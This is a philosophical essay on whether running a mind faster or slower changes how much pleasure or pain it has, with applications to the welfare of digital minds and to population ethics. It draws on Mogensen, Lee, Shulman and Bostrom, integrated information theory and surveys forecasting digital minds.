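Mogensen accepts that pains have a felt duration but doubts that it matters. Lee denies that a stretch of experience has any built-in felt length. He imagines two subjects, Slowly and Quickly, where perceiving a one-second event is like the same thing for Slowly as perceiving a two-second event is for Quickly. Lee thinks two subjects could differ in this way, but he rejects the natural explanation that Slowly's stream of experience has a greater felt length per second.

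Part of Lee's evidence comes from an illusion. When people see or hear one odd item in a series of identical ones, the odd one seems to last longer. If the whole stream of consciousness had a single subjective measure, everything else people experienced at that moment should seem to last longer too. But an odd sound doesn't make a light flickering at the same time seem to flicker more slowly. Lee thinks the nearest thing to the felt length of an experience is how long it seems to have lasted when we look back on it.

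He admits that this makes it hard to say how much pain someone has had. Economists and psychologists usually add up the intensity of the pain over clock time. Lee believes that most people would, on reflection, rather add it up over subjective time, but this is impossible if subjective time has no measure. How long the pain seems in retrospect is a poor substitute. Mogensen imagines a mind that remembers nothing from more than a second ago. Two minutes of pain would seem no longer to it than one, but would surely be worse.

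Mogensen's solution is to build up the felt duration of a long pain from the felt durations of its short parts, so that nobody has to feel the whole length at once. This works if the parts come in units. Frames could serve as units, but amounts of thought are harder to count. Psychologists who study human memory count "chunks", which are things people handle as single items, such as the word "apple" or the number 1492. It's unclear what would count as one chunk for a honeybee. Mogensen compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

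Physical units are easier to count but may have little to do with experience. Tomasik considered a theoretical model in which neurons fire on average 6.18 times per second in mice and 1.68 times in humans. Weighting by firing rate would make a second of a mouse's pain count 3.7 times as much as a second of a human's, but he wondered whether firing rate is related to the rate of experience at all.

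The lack of a common unit is a serious problem when comparing a bird with a person, but much less of one when comparing a mind with a faster copy of itself. In Lee's example, every process in your brain runs twice as fast, so any unit, whether chunks, nerve impulses or something else, gives the same ratio of two to one. The odd sound affects only some of the brain's timing mechanisms, so we can't infer from it what happens when all of them speed up. Lee's argument therefore counts against Schukraft's multipliers for animals much more than against the claim that Simone's lives are equally good.

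### Why being unable to tell isn't enough

Mogensen separately challenges that claim. In the published version, he grants that if Simone's lives were equally good, felt duration would be a plausible explanation, but he denies that we have good reason to think they are equally good.

People usually say that the lives must be equal because Simone could never tell them apart. For this argument to work, the two experiences have to be indistinguishable all the way through, not just at the end. Six minutes of pain is clearly worse than one minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes of it, even though nobody could tell during the last minute which they had. To check whether two experiences are indistinguishable throughout, we have to decide which point in one to compare with which point in the other.

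Simone's fast and slow lives are easy to tell apart if we compare them at the same clock time. Half an hour after the start, she might be middle-aged in the fast run and newborn in the slow one. If we compare them at the same stage of life, she can't tell them apart at any point. But that comparison assumes that what counts is how far through her life she is, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Comparing them by the clock assumes the opposite, as Mogensen acknowledges.

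Mogensen shows that two pains can be indistinguishable under a neutral rule without being equally bad. Under this rule, two experiences are indistinguishable if there is any way to pair their instants so that the subject can't tell the paired instants apart. In the example, one mind exists for one second, feels exactly the same pain throughout, and remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds. A second mind is just like it but exists for two seconds. Each instant *t* of the short pain can be paired with the instant 2*t* of the long one. This pairing covers every instant of both, and no two paired instants feel different. The pains are therefore indistinguishable under the rule, but two seconds of the pain are surely worse than one.

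The example also raises a problem for the view that Simone's lives are equal. Suppose we run the one-second mind at half speed, so that its pain lasts two seconds. If speed makes no difference, this pain is only half as bad as that of the mind that exists for two seconds at normal speed. Yet both pains now last two seconds and feel the same at every instant. They differ only in the underlying processing, where the mind at normal speed goes through twice as many physical events. People who agree with Stafforini can accept this, since they already count steps of processing, but they can no longer say that they measure pain by how long it feels.

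### The same events in half the time

The other argument for equality that Mogensen discusses is about computation. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, defined by the sequence of states it passes through. The model doesn't represent how long each state lasts. According to the argument, if the mind is a computation of this kind, the time the computation takes can't affect how good or bad the mind's experiences are.

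Mogensen thinks this mistakes an omission from the model for a fact about the mind. Critics of the computational theory of mind have long complained that Turing machines leave out time, and the theory's defenders reply that we can add assumptions about how long the brain needs for each operation. Neither side treats the omission as evidence that time doesn't matter.

One reply to Mogensen compares two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one of them in half the time. In the faster brain, signals travel twice as fast and each neuron fires after half the delay. The reply holds that any plausible theory of consciousness, not just a computational one, should imply that the two brains have equal amounts of pleasure and pain. Mogensen says in a note that one could make similar arguments using biological minds, though he finds such cases harder to imagine.

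This is a better argument than the one about Turing machines, because it doesn't depend on a disputed theory of mind and it gives the right result for the pains of one and two seconds. A mind that exists for two seconds at normal speed goes through twice as many events as one that exists for one second. Mogensen can still answer that any account of the basis of consciousness, computational or not, is probably incomplete if it leaves out time, because experience takes time and a list of events in order omits how long they took.

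But the missing times don't seem to explain anything about what either experience is like. The two brains have the same thoughts, feel the same throbs and form the same memories. Their timing explains when these occur and how the brains interact with a world that hasn't changed speed. Some philosophers hold that an experience of a one-second change must itself last a second, which would mean that the fast brain can't have the same experiences as the slow one. Mogensen mentions this view but doesn't rely on it. Without it, he has shown that some arguments for equality fail, but not that the fast brain has less pain. In his working paper, he even allows that Simone's lives might be equal because they share deeper properties that aren't essentially about time, such as involving the same computations.

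Relativistic time dilation doesn't help decide between the two views. One contributor to Tomasik's discussion worried that, if clock time counts, the amount of pain would depend on who was measuring. Mogensen proposes measuring objective duration by the subject's own clock. The amount of pain then doesn't depend on the observer, and the two views give the same amount in cases of time dilation.

Simone's fast and slow runs on a computer may also differ less in clock time spent conscious than they appear to. On a conventional chip, a faster clock only shortens the time that settled gates spend waiting for the next tick. If she is conscious only while the gates are changing, both runs contain the same number of nanoseconds of consciousness, and the two lives are equal even if clock time is what matters. Mogensen notes that gaps in consciousness could undermine the assumption that the runs differ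 in objective duration. This holds only while there is waiting time left to cut, and only if she is unconscious during it.

### What integrated information theory adds

None of IIT's proponents appears to have applied the theory to this dispute, so what follows is a derivation from their definitions.

If IIT is right, Simone's simulated lives on an ordinary computer contain none of her experiences, and replaying them faster would neither help nor harm her copies. But if the faster of the two brains is a uniformly accelerated version of the slower one, the speed-scaling result applies, and the two have the same experience whenever they are in matching states. IIT reaches this conclusion without assuming that the mind is a computation, a view its proponents reject.

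Integrated information theory also offers a way to match the two lives that depends neither on the clock nor on how long anything feels, which is to pair the first step of one system with the first step of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Mogensen's pairing of one second with two then fails. If a step lasts a millisecond, the short pain has 1,000 steps and the long one has 2,000, so they can't be paired one to one. A supporter of equality could say that two lives are equally good if their steps match all the way through, without implying that two seconds of pain are no worse than one. The objection about continuous minds is also much weaker, because every complex in the published theory has a step of finite length.

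It is unclear which steps to match. Under the window rule, the two lives contain the same number of moments of pain. Under the update rule, the slow life contains twice as many if everything in the universe shares the same micro updates, because counting them is then equivalent to measuring clock time. So we still have to choose between lived time and clock time, now as a choice between two ways of counting moments, and the definitions leave that choice open.

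The update rule would also remove the gaps that Mogensen needed to make frames matter. As long as the complex persists, it has a state, and so an experience, at every micro update. The gap *y* is then zero, so the largest possible factor of increase, 1 + *y* / *x*, is one.

Whichever steps one matches, IIT doesn't imply anything about whether a state matters more if it lasts longer. Φ has no units of time, so someone who thinks a longer-lasting pain is worse can multiply by clock time, and someone who thinks only the sequence of states matters can decline to, while both accept every definition in the theory.

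Suppose somebody slows a brain in agony by a factor of a billion, uniformly and without destroying its complex. One second's worth of agony would then take 32 years. If clock time determines how bad a pain is, this is as bad as 32 years of agony at normal speed, even though the person lives through only a second's worth of experience. Speeding the brain up by the same factor would pack 32 years of agony, with all its fear, exhaustion and loss of hope, into a single second, and by clock time that would be no worse than an ordinary second of equally intense pain. Both results are hard to believe, which is a better reason to prefer lived time than the claim that the subject couldn't tell the difference. But rejecting them is a judgement about value, and the theory's account of what each state is gives no reason to share that judgement.

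## What follows for populations of fast and slow minds?

People who build digital minds have to decide how many to run and how fast, and the best choice can depend on whether lived time or clock time counts. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list speed among nine ways a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", a being far more efficient than any human at turning resources into well-being. They argue that at least some of these ways are likely to work, and that a future with the most possible welfare would therefore consist mostly of digital minds.

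Computer clock speeds are millions of times higher than the firing rates of neurons. Shulman and Bostrom infer from this that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. They think such a mind would gain thousands of years' worth of well-being if it fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year. The inference about speed is loose, since a chip's clock speed and the speed of a mind running on it can differ greatly. The claim about well-being is the lived-time view, which anyone persuaded by Mogensen's objections would reject.

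Running minds faster also costs money. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulations. He argues that running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human one. If so, a lived year costs about the same at any of those speeds, and a fixed budget buys about as many lived years whether it is spent on faster minds or on more of them.

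Speed changes who gets those years. A rich digital mind could buy a thousand years of life within one calendar year, whereas a rich person gets only one. This partly answers a complaint in the forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse one mind outweighing humans with many minds doing so together. The complaint is fair about rapid copying, which is also on their list, but a faster mind gets the extra life itself.

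The same reasoning makes speed alarming when minds suffer. If lived time counts, 8,000 minds in constant pain at a million times human speed have as much pain in a year as 8 billion people in equally intense pain, rather than the 8,000 people they would match if clock time counts.

### Do forecasts of digital minds take speed into account?

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, mostly specialists in digital minds, AI, forecasting or philosophy. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly human welfare capacity, meaning the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally. They asked respondents to assume that the first such mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would then take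 for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans.

| Humans matched | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The figures are also not consistently adjusted for speed. Some respondents mentioned that a digital mind could have many more experiences than a human in the same time. Another consideration was that this would add nothing if welfare depends on objective duration. It was also unclear whether the question meant capacity at one moment or added up over time. A mind at speed 1,000 might count as one human on the first reading and as 1,000 on the second. Multiplying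 the medians by a speed would not reliably correct them, because some respondents may already have included speed in their estimates.

A count of digital minds can easily leave out their speed, as one consideration in the survey shows. If a digital mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as some people attribute to the brain, a trillion minds need 10²⁷. But the same computers could run a billion minds at 1,000 times the speed. The number of operations per second determines only the number of minds multiplied by their speed.

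Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they have experiences. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that spans several orders of magnitude. To compare kinds of system, he multiplies their number by their active hours per year and by a score for how strongly they show the traits, with no factor for speed.

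That simplification is sensible for companions. Shiller sees no obvious reason for a virtual friend to have much more subjective time in a conversation than its human partner, although he allows that it might overthink its replies if computing were cheap enough. He gives virtual friends six active hours a week and a score of 0.87, or about 270 weighted hours a year. A robot nanny, with twelve hours a day and a score of 0.44, has about 1,900. If the friend thought ten times faster than a person while active, and hours were measured in subjective time, it would have more weighted hours than the nanny.

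Leaving out speed is harder to defend for systems that don't have to keep pace with people. Shiller finds that the expected number of digital minds, unlike the median, depends mostly on unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of simulated people and replacements for office workers. A speed multiplier could matter most for these minds, because simulated people could live entirely among others running at the same speed, and an artificial researcher might be worth more to its owner the faster it thought.

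### One mind at speed 1,000 or 1,000 minds at speed 1

Suppose someone has a thousand identical computers for one year. They can use all of them to run one mind at 1,000 times human speed, or run a separate mind at human speed on each one. Every mind begins and ends within the year and is equally happy at every moment. Storage requires no resources, and the computing power a mind needs is exactly proportional to its speed. At human speed, the grain is 100 milliseconds.

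| | One fast mind | 1,000 slow minds |
|---|---|---|
| Clock years of experience | 1 | 1,000 |
| Lived years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Moments, by the window rule | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |

The two options are equally good if we add up happiness over moments, but the slow minds have a thousand times as much if we add it up over clock time. The same is true of pain, so if we count by clock time, someone who had to run a fixed amount of painful processing should do it as fast as possible, in as few minds as possible.

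The result for clock time depends on every slow mind being conscious all year. Suppose the owner instead has one very fast computer that runs the 1,000 slow minds in turn, for a fraction of a second each. If a mind has no experience while it waits, each is conscious for only a thousandth of the year, and together they have one clock year of experience, the same as the fast mind. Whether clock time favours the slow minds then depends on how the computer schedules them.

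If storage is free, measuring happiness by clock time also has an implication that is hard to accept. The owner could run a million minds at a thousandth of human speed. Each would live through less than nine hours' worth of experience in the year, but by the clock they would have a million years of happiness in total. By this measure, running even more minds even more slowly would be better still.

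### What speed really costs

Hardware costs can break the tie between the two options, and the cost of storage favours the fast mind. Suppose storing a mind costs as much as running it at human speed. A slow mind then costs two units, one for storage and one for processing, while the fast mind costs 1,001, one for storage and 1,000 for processing. The same money would buy only 500 slow minds, with half as many lived years in total.

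Slow minds do better if hardware requirements grow faster than speed. If each doubling of speed takes 2.2 times the hardware instead of twice, the thousand computers can run a single mind at only about 430 times human speed. In a calendar year that mind lives about 430 years, compared with 1,000 for the slow minds combined. A small departure from Hanson's near-proportional cost can therefore make a large difference after ten doublings.

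The cost of running an emulation can stay close to proportional to its speed as long as more computers can share the work. A brain does many things at once, so an emulation can divide its neurons among more chips. Eventually there is too little work left to divide, and any further speedup requires faster chips. Running a chip faster usually requires a higher voltage, and the energy used for each switching operation rises with the square of the voltage. If running a chip 20 per cent faster takes 20 per cent more voltage, each operation uses 44 per cent more energy.

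The speed of light sets a further limit. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross a brain, at 1,000 times human speed it has to arrive within 10 microseconds, in which light travels three kilometres. At a million times human speed, light travels only three metres in the time available, so the whole machine has to fit into a room. Shulman and Bostrom accept that each further increase in speed gets more expensive near the limits of technology. If lived time counts, the best speed is therefore probably intermediate, fast enough to spread the cost of storage over many lived years but slow enough to avoid the steepest costs of speed.

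### Three views about populations

So far, the comparison has added up happiness, following the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. The average view ranks them by welfare per life. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some threshold. Supporters of the critical-level view want to avoid the conclusion that a large enough number of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

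One year of happiness counts as 1, with the year measured either in lived time or by the clock. The thresholds below are arbitrary and can apply to each life, each clock year or each moment. When they apply to each moment, the table gives the total for a lived year's worth of moments.

| View | Fast mind, lived time | Slow minds, lived time | Fast mind, clock time | Slow minds, clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
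| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Critical level: 50 per life | 950 | −49,000 | −49 | −49,000 |
| Critical level: 0.2 per clock year | 999.8 | 800 | 0.8 | 800 |
| Critical level: 0.2 per lived year | 800 | 800 | −199 | 800 |

The total view ranks the two options equally in lived time and favors the slow minds in clock time, whereas the average view ranks them equally in clock time and favors the fast mind in lived time. The average also depends on who else exists, even if the addition makes none of those people better or worse off. If there are already 1,000 people with a lifetime welfare of 80 each, adding the fast mind raises the average to about 81 in lived time, while adding the slow minds halves it to about 40.

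On a critical-level view that counts lived time, which option is better depends on what the threshold applies to. If it is 50 per life, creating the slow minds is disastrous, because each has only one year to reach it. If it is 0.2 per clock year, the fast mind has a modest advantage, because it has to meet the threshold for one year and the slow minds for 1,000 between them. Raising that threshold to 1.5 lowers the slow minds' value to −500 but leaves the fast mind's at 998.5. If the threshold applies to each moment, the options tie. At 1.5 per lived year, for example, both have a value of −500.

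Someone who measures welfare in lived time has little reason to set a threshold in clock time. The fast mind would clear it a thousand times more easily than a slow one, even though none of its moments is happier. A threshold per moment avoids this, but it subtracts the same amount from every moment and no longer tests whether a life as a whole is good enough. The view therefore becomes a total view with a higher standard for what counts as a good moment.

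A threshold per life avoids that problem, but it favors long lives rather than speed. Suppose the owner uses the thousand computers to run 1,000 minds one after another, each at 1,000 times human speed. Each mind exists for less than nine hours and lives through one year. Measured in lived time, these fast minds have the same value as the slow ones on the average view and under the threshold of 50 per life. Speed helped the single fast mind only by letting it fit a long life into the year.

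Such short lives are plausible. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead companies to frequently delete obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones. Whether a replacement begins a new life or continues an old one would then matter a great deal if a threshold applies to each life, but not at all on the total view. Caviola and Saad considered giving their respondents a rule for telling digital minds apart, but struggled to find a suitable one.

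Shulman and Bostrom point out that speed matters especially to people who think we have duties only to those who exist. If one mind already exists at human speed, the owner can create 999 more minds or give the existing one 999 extra lived years. On this view, if lived time counts, the owner should speed up the existing mind, because creating new minds does nothing for anyone who already exists. If clock time counts, speeding up the existing mind does nothing for it, and the owner has no reason to prefer either option.

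### If ordinary computers have no minds

If IIT is right about conventional computers, they contain no minds, so the owner of a thousand of them has no reason to choose between the options for the minds' sake. Shiller's headcount could still be accurate, since a system without experiences can have the traits he looks for. Caviola and Saad's definition requires experience, so their count for ordinary hardware would be zero, however many emulations it ran.

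The survey's respondents were more optimistic about software. Their median probability was 88 per cent that some brain simulation could in principle have experiences, and 70 per cent that some machine-learning system could. They also thought the first digital mind would most likely be a machine-learning system.

Being unsure about IIT doesn't change how the two options compare on the total view. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that ordinary computers can have minds. If value is counted in lived time, the expected value of each option falls from 1,000 to 500, and the options still tie. The slow minds keep their thousandfold advantage if value is counted in clock time. The uncertainty does change how much of the hardware budget the owner should spend on digital minds rather than on people.

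The comparison of the population views also still holds, because it would apply to any fast and slow minds, including those on neuromorphic hardware. The tie in lived time is less secure because it depends on the window rule. Under the update rule, if all minds share the same micro updates, the slow minds have a thousand times as many moments as the fast minds.

The cost of running a mind faster would have to be recalculated. This follows from IIT's definitions but is not a published result. On a conventional computer, a thousand machines can speed up one emulation by sharing its work. On a fully neuromorphic computer, each neuron already has its own circuit, so adding more circuits doesn't speed up the mind. Slowing the mind down doesn't free any circuits for another mind either, because its complex needs all of them the whole time.

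Each such machine could support one mind, and its circuits would determine how fast that mind could run. The owner of a thousand machines would therefore not have to choose between one fast mind and 1,000 slow ones. If the circuits worked 1,000 times faster than neurons, as those of BrainScaleS-2 nominally do, the owner could have 1,000 fast minds, which would together experience a million years of life in a single calendar year. Slowing them to human speed might save energy, but it would reduce that total to 1,000 years without allowing the machines to support any more minds.
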